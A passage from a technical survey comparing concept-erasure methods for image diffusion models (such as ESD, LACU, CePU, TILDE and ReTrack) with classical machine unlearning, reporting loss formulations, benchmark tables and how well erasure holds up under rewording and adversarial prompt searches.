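*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this kind of damage. Strong erasure often made the model worse at counting, spatial relations and attribute binding (giving each object its own properties, as in "a red cube and a blue ball"). Methods that preserved these abilities often failed to remove nudity robustly.

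For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zheng and colleagues report only FID and CLIP scores, neither of which directly tests counting or spatial relations. OPSD-Erase may have avoided this trade-off on that model, but we can't tell from these scores. The evidence is better for Z-Image, where the GenEval score fell by about two points after OPSD-Erase removed sexual content.

Erasing a concept can also cause a model to give properties to the wrong object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this attribute leakage and reports it in edited models, along with effects on neighbouring concepts.

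Removing a small detail shows the trade-off most directly, since everything else in the picture should stay. Kusumba and colleagues removed the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from Pegasus. ESD removed these details more thoroughly than EraseFlow, scoring 94 against about 83. On a score that also counts the rest of the requested picture, ESD got 59 and EraseFlow got 76. The test used only ten prompts per detail.

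### Erasing one concept after another

Removal requests usually arrive over time. With each new request, a developer can either return to the original weights and erase every requested concept again, or edit the latest model. Lee and colleagues tried both with Concept Ablation. Starting again preserved other abilities much better, but the training time grew with every request. Editing the latest model took less training time but led to the collapse after twelve styles.

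They trace the collapse to parameter drift, the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. This distance grew quickly with successive edits but stayed almost constant when the same concepts were erased together. If $L$ is the loss on concepts that the model should keep, a second-order approximation gives

$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|+\tfrac12\|H\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

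where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero, so the last term matters most, and doubling the drift can quadruple the harm. This is only an upper limit, because a large change in a harmless direction may do no damage. The best remedy in the study relies on direction. It removes from each update the part that would affect concepts close to the target.

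*Distill, Forget, Repeat* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher for the same problem. After each removal, the edited model becomes the frozen teacher for the next. The teacher generates images from erase prompts, training adds noise to them, and the student learns to match the teacher's prediction under a replacement prompt. The loss also covers retention prompts and penalises changes to the weights.

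The revised version, LACU (Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning), chooses each replacement from ten candidates, taking the one whose noise predictions are closest to those for the erase prompt so that the student has to change as little as possible. It uses the same distance to find the ten related concepts most at risk and adds them to the retention prompts.

The table shows the results after ten removals from Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five orders of removal. A vision-language model judged the pictures.

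| Method | Erasure successful | Related concepts still drawn | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| EraseFlow | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| ESD-x | 96% | 9% | 8% |
| Concept Ablation | 90% | 34% | 34% |
| Gradient projection (Lee and colleagues) | 83% | 61% | 71% |
| LACU | 90% | 72% | 87% |

The models with the highest erasure scores can hardly generate anything, so those scores mean little. After one removal, EraseFlow had already reduced the score for unrelated concepts to 53%, compared with 89% for the unedited model. It was designed for single erasures, and George and colleagues ran all these comparisons, so better settings might improve the results.

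LACU can erase concepts repeatedly even though it is off-policy, meaning that its training states come from the teacher's pictures. Repeated erasure therefore does not require on-policy states. OPSD-Erase also still worked after ten removals, but on a different model and with different concepts. Both methods use a loss that compares the student with a frozen teacher on retention prompts.

LACU's ablations support the importance of that loss. With only the penalty on weight changes, the model still generated 39% of related concepts and 78% of unrelated ones. With only the retention prompts, it generated 61% and 85%, and using both raised these to 74% and 87%. Both help, but the retention prompts help more. The choice of replacement also has a large effect. With fixed replacements, the same system generated only 41% of related concepts and 55% of unrelated ones.

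Each removal with LACU takes about an hour on three H100 GPUs, far longer than EraseFlow takes but far less time than retraining the model.

### Models that sample in a few steps

Many image models are now distilled, or trained to imitate a slower model while generating each image in only two to eight steps. Erasing a concept from the slow model and distilling it again would take a lot of computing time. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite 32 GPU-hours for one distillation method and 36 hours on 72 processors for another. Their method, CePU, edits the fast model directly in about 15 minutes on a single workstation card.

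CePU builds on preference training, which uses pairs of pictures. An image editor turns an unsafe picture into a safe one with the same layout, and training makes the safe version more likely than the unsafe one. The usual loss estimates likelihood from the error in predicted noise. For an ordinary diffusion model this is equivalent to the error in the predicted picture, up to a factor:

$$\|x_0-\hat x_0\|^2=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t^2}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2$$

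Some distilled models calculate the picture differently, by mixing part of the current state into the output:

$$\hat x_0=a_t x_t+b_t\,\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

A smaller noise error guarantees a smaller picture error only if $a_t=0$ and $b_t=1$. Patel and colleagues therefore use the consistency error, the difference between the pictures the model predicts from two neighbouring noise levels. Training lowers this error for safe pictures and raises it for unsafe ones, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The derivation leaves out interactions between steps, so Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

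The table gives the number of NudeNet detections over six sets of prompts, with four sampling steps. "Change" is LPIPS, which measures how much the pictures for harmless prompts differ in appearance after the edit, where 0 means no difference.

| Method | DreamShaper-V8-LCM, detections | Change | SD-Turbo, detections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.274 | 33 | 0.479 |
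| Concept Ablation | 152 | 0.341 | 633 | 0.338 |
| Usual preference loss | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

CePU has the best results on both models, but the older losses work better than the theory might suggest. The usual preference loss still removed more than 90% of detections, and FlowErase showed that ordinary squared-error distillation can work on FLUX.1 Schnell, although with 12 steps. SD-Turbo's developers didn't distil it as a consistency model, so CePU's large lead there must have some cause beyond the one in the derivation.

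CePU's advantage is clearer when the model has to keep concepts similar to the removed one. Before editing, a classifier recognised other celebrities in 68% of DreamShaper's pictures of them. Removing Brad Pitt lowered this to 59% with CePU, 21% with ESD-x and 12% with Concept Ablation.

Developers could also build erasure into the distillation itself. According to George and colleagues, Score Forgetting Distillation uses a distillation loss to steer a model away from an unwanted concept. On-policy methods may also suit fast models, because a four-step rollout takes less than a tenth of the compute of a 50-step one.

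Staff at Amazon worked on CePU, staff at Sony AI on LACU and staff at Ant Group on OPSD-Erase. All three groups tested their methods on publicly available models, and their results don't show whether any company erases concepts this way before releasing a model. Training time is unlikely to deter a developer who can afford to build an image model, but the loss of unrelated abilities might.

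## How these methods compare with classical machine unlearning

The word "unlearning" comes from older research on removing individual records from trained models, mainly for privacy. EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model that trained on someone's medical record may have memorised it, so deleting the file is not enough.

### A model that never saw the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give a strict definition. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the records come up, so one dataset can lead to many different models. Let $A(D)$ be the random result of training on a dataset $D$, and let $U$ be a procedure that unlearns the records $D_f$. Unlearning succeeds if

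$$U\big(A(D),D_f\big)\overset{d}{=}A(D\setminus D_f)$$

where the symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The unlearned model must be one that training without the records could equally well have produced.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition exactly but is slow. Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA method (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) shortens retraining by preparing for deletions in advance. The trainer splits the data into shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on each prediction. During training, the trainer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before each addition. To delete a record, the trainer goes back to the weights saved before its slice was added and retrains only that model from there, without the record.

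With 20 shards, one deletion affects a twentieth of the data. Eight random deletions typically affect six or seven shards, so the speed advantage over full retraining shrinks quickly. On a simple dataset of purchases, processing eight deletions was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points.

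SISA suits image generators poorly. It normally combines its models' predictions by voting, which doesn't work for images. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which applies SISA to generated data, instead pools samples from the separate models. A text-to-image developer would have to train and store many models, each on one shard of the captions. Nudity would also appear in nearly every shard, so removing it would require retraining almost all the models.

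### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model and aim to get close to a retrained one. The most direct is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the deleted images:

$$L_{\text{ascent}}=-\,\mathbb E_{x_0\in D_f,\,t,\,\epsilon}\big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

This loss has no minimum. If the true noise is 0.5, a prediction of 5 lowers the loss and a prediction of 50 lowers it much further, so training can keep lowering the loss until the model is useless. ESD also pushes predictions away from unwanted content, but it trains them towards a fixed target.

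*SalUn* (2023), which covers both classifiers and image generators, limits the damage by changing fewer weights. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes it as a combination of random labels and a saliency mask. The trainer gives the deleted examples wrong labels, such as "truck" for a dog, and fine-tunes only the weights the mask selects. ANT later used a similar saliency map to choose which weights to change.

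*Selective Amnesia* (2023) starts from Bayes' rule. If $D_r$ is the data to keep and $\theta$ the weights, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=\log p(\theta\mid D)-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\text{const}$$

The first term on the right favours weights that suited the full dataset. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique for preventing accidental forgetting, approximates this term with a penalty on changing important weights. The second term lowers the probability of the deleted data, which is gradient ascent again. Diffusion models can't easily compute that probability, so the method uses a surrogate objective that trains the model to produce different pictures for the forgotten label. It also trains on the model's own samples of everything else. In practice, the method resembles Concept Ablation with a weight penalty.

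A model's answers are a poor guide to how close these methods come to retraining. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) removed the digit 3 from small classifiers and compared them with retrained ones. Deleting the output for that digit reduced its recognition to zero, the same as retraining. But the paper also scored how well the digit could be recovered from each model. Deleting the output left this score at 0.97, the same as the original model's, while five retrained models scored between 0.47 and 0.71. A simplified SalUn also recognised no 3s and scored 0.95. Unsafe rates for image generators likewise measure only outputs.

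Inspecting a model's weights can't prove that a record was deleted. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical result that two datasets with no records in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. The strongest proof that a model never used a record is therefore the history of its training, which SISA provides.

### Good and bad teachers

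Classifier unlearning also used teacher models before they became common in concept erasure. In 2023, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed an incompetent teacher, which is an untrained network with random weights. The student imitates the incompetent teacher on the deleted records and a competent teacher on the rest, so its answers about the deleted records become uninformed guesses.

Results for this method are mixed. In tests by Kurmanji and colleagues on image classifiers, it was the fastest method but failed to forget and reduced accuracy. *RULER* (2026) adapted it to tabular data, replacing the competent teacher with correct labels. This version passed tests of the model's outputs for each of the three fractions of the data to be forgotten.

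Kurmanji and colleagues' own method, SCRUB, has one teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, and a student that obeys it selectively. If $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the possible labels of $x$, the loss is

$$L=\frac{a}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)+\frac{b}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r}\ell\big(p_S(x),y\big)-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

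The first sum keeps the student close to the teacher on the $N_r$ retained examples, and the second is ordinary training on their correct labels $y$. The last sum pushes the student away from the teacher on the $N_f$ deleted examples. These aims interfere with each other and make the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the deleted data and a pass over the retained data, and finishes with extra passes over the retained data.

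Like classical unlearning, concept erasure can give the model an output to copy or one to move away from. The incompetent teacher supplies a definite output to copy, as does the safe target prompt in Concept Ablation and OPSD-Erase. SCRUB and ESD mainly specify what to move away from, though ESD's target also fixes how far to move.

A third kind of teacher is meant to approximate the retrained model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains a new teacher on a small support set. The final result changed little whether the teacher stopped training at 30% or 99% training accuracy, so a rough substitute for retraining may be enough for classifiers.

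### Deleting records and deleting an idea

The shared methods can hide how different the two goals are:

| | Classical unlearning | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What to remove | Listed training records | Any picture of an idea, including new ones |
| Standard of success | A model retrained without the records | Often the original model's behaviour under a safe prompt |
| Usual tests | Membership inference, comparison with retrained models | Detectors and adversarial prompts |
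| Main purpose | Privacy | Safety |

Classical unlearning starts with a list of records to remove, whereas erasing a concept such as nudity requires someone to decide what it covers, including whether a Renaissance painting counts. The reference for classical unlearning is a model retrained without those records, so it depends only on the remaining data and the training procedure. Concept erasure has no such natural reference, so the developer chooses one.

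The tests can even require opposite results. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, for example from how confidently the model handles it. Suppose classifiers retrained without the deleted photographs still label 80% of them correctly. An unlearned classifier that labels only 5% correctly has forgotten too much, because its unusual errors reveal which photographs were deleted. For safety, a developer would normally want generated images to contain nudity as rarely as possible, even if users can tell that the model has been edited.

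Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the definition of forgetting should depend on the application. To remove a harmful bias, SCRUB trains until the error on the deleted data is as high as possible. For privacy, it then "rewinds" to the earlier saved model whose error on the deleted data is closest to the final model's error on similar examples that were never in the training set.

That procedure relies on a model's ability to be right about examples it never saw, which matters even more for image generators. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can learn to draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained without photographs of nudes might still compose a nude from swimwear, statues and anatomical drawings. In the ESD tests, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced about half as many exposed body parts as version 1.4, despite its filtered training data. Some explicit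 images may have slipped through the filter, so this result doesn't show how much of the nudity the model composed from other kinds of images.

A model retrained without the deleted data would meet the classical definition of unlearning, but it would still be unsafe if it drew nudes. Erasing a concept, in turn, doesn't guarantee that the model forgets individual training images. Concept Ablation removed Van Gogh's style, but the model could still reproduce *The Starry Night* from its title. If that picture had been someone's private photograph, erasing the concept would not have protected them.

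### ReTrack and the nearest remaining images

*ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical goal to diffusion models, removing chosen training images by redirecting the sampling trajectory. It trains the model directly on states near a deleted image, where the model has to change. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining images would eventually have the same effect, but it rarely reaches those states.

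The trainer first finds the $k$ remaining images $N_k(u)$ that are closest to each deleted image $u$. Training adds noise to the deleted image, giving $x_t=\alpha_t u+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and then treats that state as if it had come from one of the neighbours:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{r\in N_k(u)}w_r\left\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t)-\frac{x_t-\alpha_t r}{\sigma_t}\right\|^2\right],\qquad w_r\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\alpha_t r\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

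The weights $w_r$ add up to one. The full loss mixes this term with ordinary training on the remaining images:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{unlearn}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

For example, suppose the deleted image is the number 2 and its remaining neighbours are 1 and 3. With mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a true noise of 0.5, the state is 1.6. The target noise is 1.25 for the neighbour at 1, which has a weight of 0.32, and −0.25 for the neighbour at 3, which has a weight of 0.68. The best single prediction is their weighted average, 0.23, which makes the model's estimate of the finished picture 2.36. Late in sampling, with mixing weights of 0.99 and 0.14, the state is 2.05 and over 99.9% of the weight falls on the neighbour at 3, so the trajectory ends at a real image that the model may keep.

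If the sum covered all the remaining images, the best prediction at every state would match that of a model trained perfectly on those images, which is why Shi and colleagues call the full loss equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. Using only the $k$ nearest images is an approximation, but it changes little because the weights fall quickly with distance. In a test on handwritten digits, increasing $k$ from 1 to 1,000 improved FID only from 2.22 to 2.01.

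ReTrack's target for each neighbour has the same form as the target in VisualErase, except that VisualErase uses an edited copy of the unwanted picture instead of a real neighbour. Both methods are off-policy.

The table shows two of the experiments. In the first, a model trained on images of digits and a few T-shirts had to unlearn the T-shirts. In the second, a model had to unlearn ten faces, one at a time. To measure how much of a face the model still remembered, the researchers added some noise to the image, had the model restore it, and compared the result with the original. SISS is an earlier method that combines ordinary training with gradient ascent.

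| Method | T-shirts among generated images | FID, digits | Similarity to deleted face | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83% | 1.2 | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.36% | 2.2 | 0.89 | 22.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 276.7 | 0.14 | 424.6 |
| SISS | 0.05% | 3.1 | 0.50 | 22.0 |
| ReTrack | 0% | 2.1 | 0.41 | 21.3 |

ReTrack removed all the T-shirts in 50 training steps with little loss of quality. Its lead over SISS on faces is less certain, because the similarity had a standard deviation of 0.16 for ReTrack and 0.11 for SISS. The ordinary training term is still necessary, because FID on the digits rose to 14.2 without it.

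Shi and colleagues also tested 48 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to copy a training picture. They used images from earlier work on SISS, which had generated 128 for each prompt and separated the near-copies from the rest. The near-copies were the images to delete, and the others were possible neighbours. ReTrack reduced the copying almost as much as gradient ascent without ruining the images. However, the main results don't include a retrained model, even for the digits, where retraining would take little compute. They show that the deleted images became hard to reproduce, but the classical definition requires more than that.

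### TILDE and the smallest sufficient change

TILDE, which George and colleagues released in July 2026, takes another idea from classical unlearning: decide what distribution the edited model should have before choosing a training method. Let $q(x\mid c)$ be the original model's distribution for prompt $c$, and let the energy $E(x)$ measure how strongly a picture shows the unwanted concept. The target $p$ solves

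$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{c,\,x\sim p}\big[E(x)\big]\le\delta$$

In words, the edited model should change as little as possible while keeping the average amount of the concept below a limit $\delta$. The solution is

$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto q(x\mid c)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where a stricter limit means a larger $\beta$. Pictures with zero energy keep their relative probabilities.

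The energy comes from CLIP. If $s$ is a picture's average similarity to short descriptions of the concept, the energy is zero up to a threshold $\tau$ and then grows exponentially:

$$E(x)=\lambda\big(e^{10(s-\tau)}-1\big)\quad\text{for } s>\tau$$

In a test on the cartoon character Pikachu, removing the threshold erased the character completely but left accuracy on related characters at only 8%, because every picture then counted as slightly Pikachu-like.

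TILDE trains on the student's own rollouts, using a version of the GFlowNet balance conditions that compares gradients instead of probabilities. If $\bar\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the sampling step, $x_s$ the next state and $\hat x_0$ the finished picture predicted from it, the student should satisfy

$$\frac{\mu_S(x_t,c)-\mu_T(x_t,c)}{\bar\sigma_t^2}\approx-\alpha_s^2\,\nabla E(\hat x_0)+g(x_s)$$

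The frozen teacher receives the same prompt as the student. A small extra network learns the correction $g$, which compensates for errors in predicting the finished picture early. When the predicted picture is harmless, the gradient of the energy is zero, so training does little to move the student away from the teacher. This protects ordinary pictures without retention prompts.

George and colleagues compared the methods on 11 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each pair of numbers, the first is the share of pictures without the erased concept and the second is the accuracy on related concepts.

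| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77% / 58% | 98% / 23% | 70% / 71% |
| Concept Ablation | 61% / 91% | 97% / 59% | 86% / 72% |
| EraseFlow | 82% / 53% | 99% / 16% | 86% / 52% |
| TILDE | 97% / 72% | 99% / 64% | 88% / 76% |

TILDE has the best balance overall, but on characters and styles it is only slightly ahead of Concept Ablation, which is much simpler. TILDE also takes three to five hours per concept, compared with about three minutes for EraseFlow. The main comparison doesn't cover nudity, for which CLIP similarity might be a less reliable energy.

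The Pikachu test also supports aiming for a whole distribution. Maximising the same energy as a reward removed the character just as thoroughly, but accuracy on unrelated prompts fell to 33%, compared with 88% for TILDE.

### Three ways to state the constraint

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, had published a more general framework two months earlier. They also minimise the change from the original distribution $q$, but they represent the unwanted concept by a distribution $q_u$, such as the original model's output for the erase prompt. Different constraints lead to different ideal models:

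- Keeping $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_u)$ above a limit gives $p\propto q^{1+\eta}/q_u^{\eta}$. This is ESD's target, with $\eta$ now following from the limit.
- Measuring both divergences in the opposite direction gives $p\propto q-a\,q_u$. This matches methods for deleting data that combine ordinary training with gradient ascent.
- Capping the average of $q_u(x)$ over the edited model's pictures gives $p\propto q\,e^{-a\,q_u}$, which resembles TILDE's solution with $q_u$ as the energy.

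To see why the choice matters, suppose the erase prompt in the earlier example gives 90% nudes, 8% people in coats and 2% people in suits. Each target below is set so that nudes fall to 8%.

| Target | Nude | Coat | Suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| $q^2/q_u$ (ESD, $\eta=1$) | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| $q-0.51\,q_u$ | 8% | 53% | 39% |
| $q\,e^{-2.85\,q_u}$ | 8% | 51% | 41% |
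| TILDE, with energy only for nudes | 8% | 55% | 37% |

ESD's target makes suits far more common than coats only because the erase prompt produces fewer suits. The other targets keep the ratio of suits to coats much closer to the original. Khalafi and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in a toy model with three clusters of points, where ESD's target pushed the remaining clusters away from the erased one.

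In training, each concept $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ that depends on how far the model is from meeting its limit $b_i$. For the first constraint the update is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\rho\,[\,b_i-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_u^i)\,]\big)$$

with step size $\rho$. A concept that is still too easy to produce gains weight, and one that has passed its limit loses weight. FlowErase-OPD also shifts effort to difficult concepts, but by a rule of thumb. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the constrained problem and this weighted version have the same optimal value, provided the network can represent the distributions involved. They acknowledge that a LoRA may fall well short of the ideal target.

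Their experiments are small. When they removed horses from pictures of cowboys in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the capped version stayed closer to the original model than ESD's target did at the same level of erasure. When they removed three faces from a face generator, adjusting the weights preserved the model better than giving every face the same weight.

### Erased models beside retrained ones

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tested erased image models against the classical standard. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of pictures in many artistic styles and then erased one style. For the reference, they fine-tuned a fresh copy without the pictures in Monet's, Picasso's and Van Gogh's styles. Their measure, also called FADE but unrelated to the video method, adds the divergences between the two models in both directions:

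$$\text{FADE}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{erased}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{erased}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

They estimate it from differences in denoising error. Lower values mean closer agreement.

| Model compared with the reference | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reference, different random seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Before erasure | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
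| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| EraseDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

Every method left the model further from the reference than it was before erasure. Yet a classifier no longer recognised the erased style in any of ESD's pictures, which would be a complete success by the usual tests.

The difference arises because the reference models, when asked for Van Gogh, drew a wrong but consistent style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, while ESD's pictures had hardly any style. Anyone who noticed the missing style could guess which artist the developer had removed. That would be a privacy failure, but it matters much less if the developer only wants to stop the model from imitating the artist or drawing nudes.

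The reference models also fall short of the classical ideal because they started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned about Van Gogh from its original training data. The experiment therefore compares erasure with leaving out the later fine-tuning pictures, and it can't show what a model with no knowledge of Van Gogh would draw.

George and colleagues used the same measure with similar references for the same three styles. TILDE came closest to the references, averaging 130, compared with 152 for Concept Ablation, 200 for ESD-x and 400 for EraseFlow. George and colleagues don't report a score for the model before erasure, which averaged 93 in Cho and colleagues' experiment. The setups differ slightly, but even TILDE probably moved the model further from the retrained reference.

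## Whether erasure holds when the prompt or the starting noise changes

Someone who gets no nudity from an edited model can reword the prompt, search for a prompt that gets around the edit, or rerun the same prompt from different starting noise. Most erasure papers test only some of these methods and report every result as an unsafe rate.

Tests with new prompts vary greatly in difficulty. Some use ordinary rewording, meaning natural prompts that training didn't include. Others use fixed adversarial prompts, taken from a list optimised earlier, often against another model. A third kind uses model-specific adversarial prompts, found by a new search against the edited model. MMA, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk are search methods, but papers also use these names for lists of prompts the searches produced. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a paper reused an old list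 or ran a new search.

### Asking for a cat in other words

Zheng and colleagues tested whether erasure holds under ordinary rewording, using the task of replacing cats with dogs. They trained with OPSD-Erase on 1,000 English prompts built from templates. They then tested each model on 100 cat prompts that followed the templates and on new cat prompts with different words and sentence structures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was given 100 new prompts, all in English, and Z-Image was given 200, half of them in Chinese. A vision-language model checked each picture for a cat.

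| Model | Cats, template wording | Cats, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 96% | 99% |
| UCE | 54% | 38% |
| SPM | 39% | 38% |
| Concept Ablation | 8% | 1% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 1% |
| Z-Image, unedited | 100% | 100% |
| ESD-style | 14% | 52% |
| DVE | 20% | 16% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

On Z-Image, OPSD-Erase failed on one of the 200 new prompts. Although it had trained only on English, the erasure carried over almost completely to Chinese. It has no such lead on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Concept Ablation, which trains off-policy on stored pictures, also failed on just one of the 100 new prompts. Concept Ablation did more harm to ordinary pictures, though, with an FID of 30.4 against 27.8 for OPSD-Erase and 27.2 before editing.

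The new English prompts don't seem harder than the templates, since UCE and Concept Ablation both drew fewer cats with them. Only the ESD-style model got much worse. The Chinese prompts may be the reason, although Zheng and colleagues don't report the two languages separately. If the model failed on 14% of the new English prompts, as it did on the templates, it would have had to fail on 90% of the Chinese ones to average 52%.

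A cat is also easy to name, so this test doesn't cover prompts that lead to a nude without any word for nudity. OPSD-Erase's low unsafe rate on I2P, where prompts rarely name the content, is better evidence for that case.

### Training on varied contexts

Many erasure methods train on a single keyword. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a concept one keyword covers. They added random noise to the vectors that represent "a photo of church" in unedited Stable Diffusion. A classifier's top prediction was a church for 86% of the pictures made without added noise, 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3 and 38% at 0.5. Many nearby vectors therefore also produce churches, and an edit that trains on only one of them may not affect the others.

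The obvious remedy is to train on many prompts, but this can do damage. If "Henry Cavill waving" has to produce the same prediction as "a man", the student learns to remove the waving along with the actor. The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Diversified Unlearning, puts the same context $k$ on both sides:

$$L=\big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,k+c)-\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,k+c_{\text{safe}})\big\|^2$$

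The target for "Henry Cavill waving" is now "a man waving", so the actor is the only difference left to learn. A language model writes contexts such as "waving", and most experiments use 20 sets of prompts per concept.

The next table shows the results when Pham and colleagues erased five objects at once. EAP is a method that looks for the concepts an edit would harm most and protects them. The first number in each pair is the share of pictures without the erased object, and the second is the share of other objects that a classifier still recognised.

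| Method | Single keyword | Varied prompts, one general target | Paired contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89% / 47% | 99% / 35% | 95% / 73% |
| EAP | 92% / 61% | 98% / 45% | 94% / 74% |

Varying only the erase prompts gave the most thorough erasure and the worst preservation. Pairing the contexts lowered erasure by a few points but preserved far more of the other objects. OPSD-Erase pairs its prompts in the same way, so some of its success in preserving ordinary pictures may come from the prompts rather than from on-policy training.

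Pham and colleagues added paired contexts to five existing methods, which improved results in 37 of 50 comparisons, made no difference in 6 and worsened them in 7. For nudity, the number of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 355 to 172 for EAP. It also fell from 39 to 26 for ACE, a stronger method that corrects both the prompted and unprompted predictions.

UCE needs a different version because it edits the cross-attention matrices directly, with no picture to limit the damage. In this version, the context makes up only 0.1% of the keyword's vector, and the calculation also protects the contexts. It removed ten celebrities more thoroughly than plain UCE, but pictures of the people the model should still draw looked less like them. Their resemblance score fell from 31 to 24 out of 100, and it fell further when the context had more weight.

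Paired contexts brought smaller gains against adversarial prompts. They lowered the success rate of three versions of the Ring-A-Bell attack against EAP from about 50% to about 40%, and left ACE's resistance to attacks about the same. The clearest gain was under an attack that uses noise instead of wording, where paired contexts reduced the score for how closely EAP's pictures resembled the erased celebrities from 39.6 to 14.9.

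### Why published rates disagree

Two papers in this report give very different unsafe rates for the same methods on UnlearnDiffAtk but mostly agree on Ring-A-Bell. SAFREE, in the table below, filters prompts during sampling and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, Zheng and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, Kusumba and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Zheng and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Kusumba and colleagues |
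|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.49% | 59.49% | 57.75% | 100% |
| ESD | 50.63% | 13.92% | 77.46% | 78.81% |
| SAFREE | 22.38% | 22.78% | 30.00% | 85.59% |
| UCE | 13.92% | 10.12% | 19.72% | 87.28% |
| MACE | 10.13% | 8.8% | 11.27% | 72.81% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.33% | 1.2% | 3.52% | 16.94% |

The two groups' rates on Ring-A-Bell agree closely for SAFREE, UCE and MACE, which rules out a much stricter detector or a badly trained copy of MACE as the cause of the differences elsewhere. The Ring-A-Bell rates for ESD do differ, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of it.

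The two sets of prompts used for UnlearnDiffAtk clearly differ, since the unedited model produces nudity for 58% of the prompts in one set and all of those in the other. But this explains only part of the gap. MACE produces 20% as much nudity as the unedited model on the first set and 73% as much on the second, while UCE produces 34% and 87% as much.

The likely explanation is that Zheng and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts, while Kusumba and colleagues ran a new search against each model. The best evidence is that ESD's rate on the list is 77%, higher than the unedited model's 58%. Erasure should not make a model produce more nudity, but a list optimised against ESD would explain this result. It would also explain why ESD fails about as often on the list as in a new search (77% and 79%), while UCE and MACE would face prompts designed for another model. Kusumba and colleagues also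 mention that AdvUnlearn trains with the same kind of attack that their evaluation uses, which suggests that they ran the attack rather than reusing a list.

Neither paper states this outright, so the explanation is an inference. Testing the same copy of MACE on both the list and a new search would show whether it is correct.

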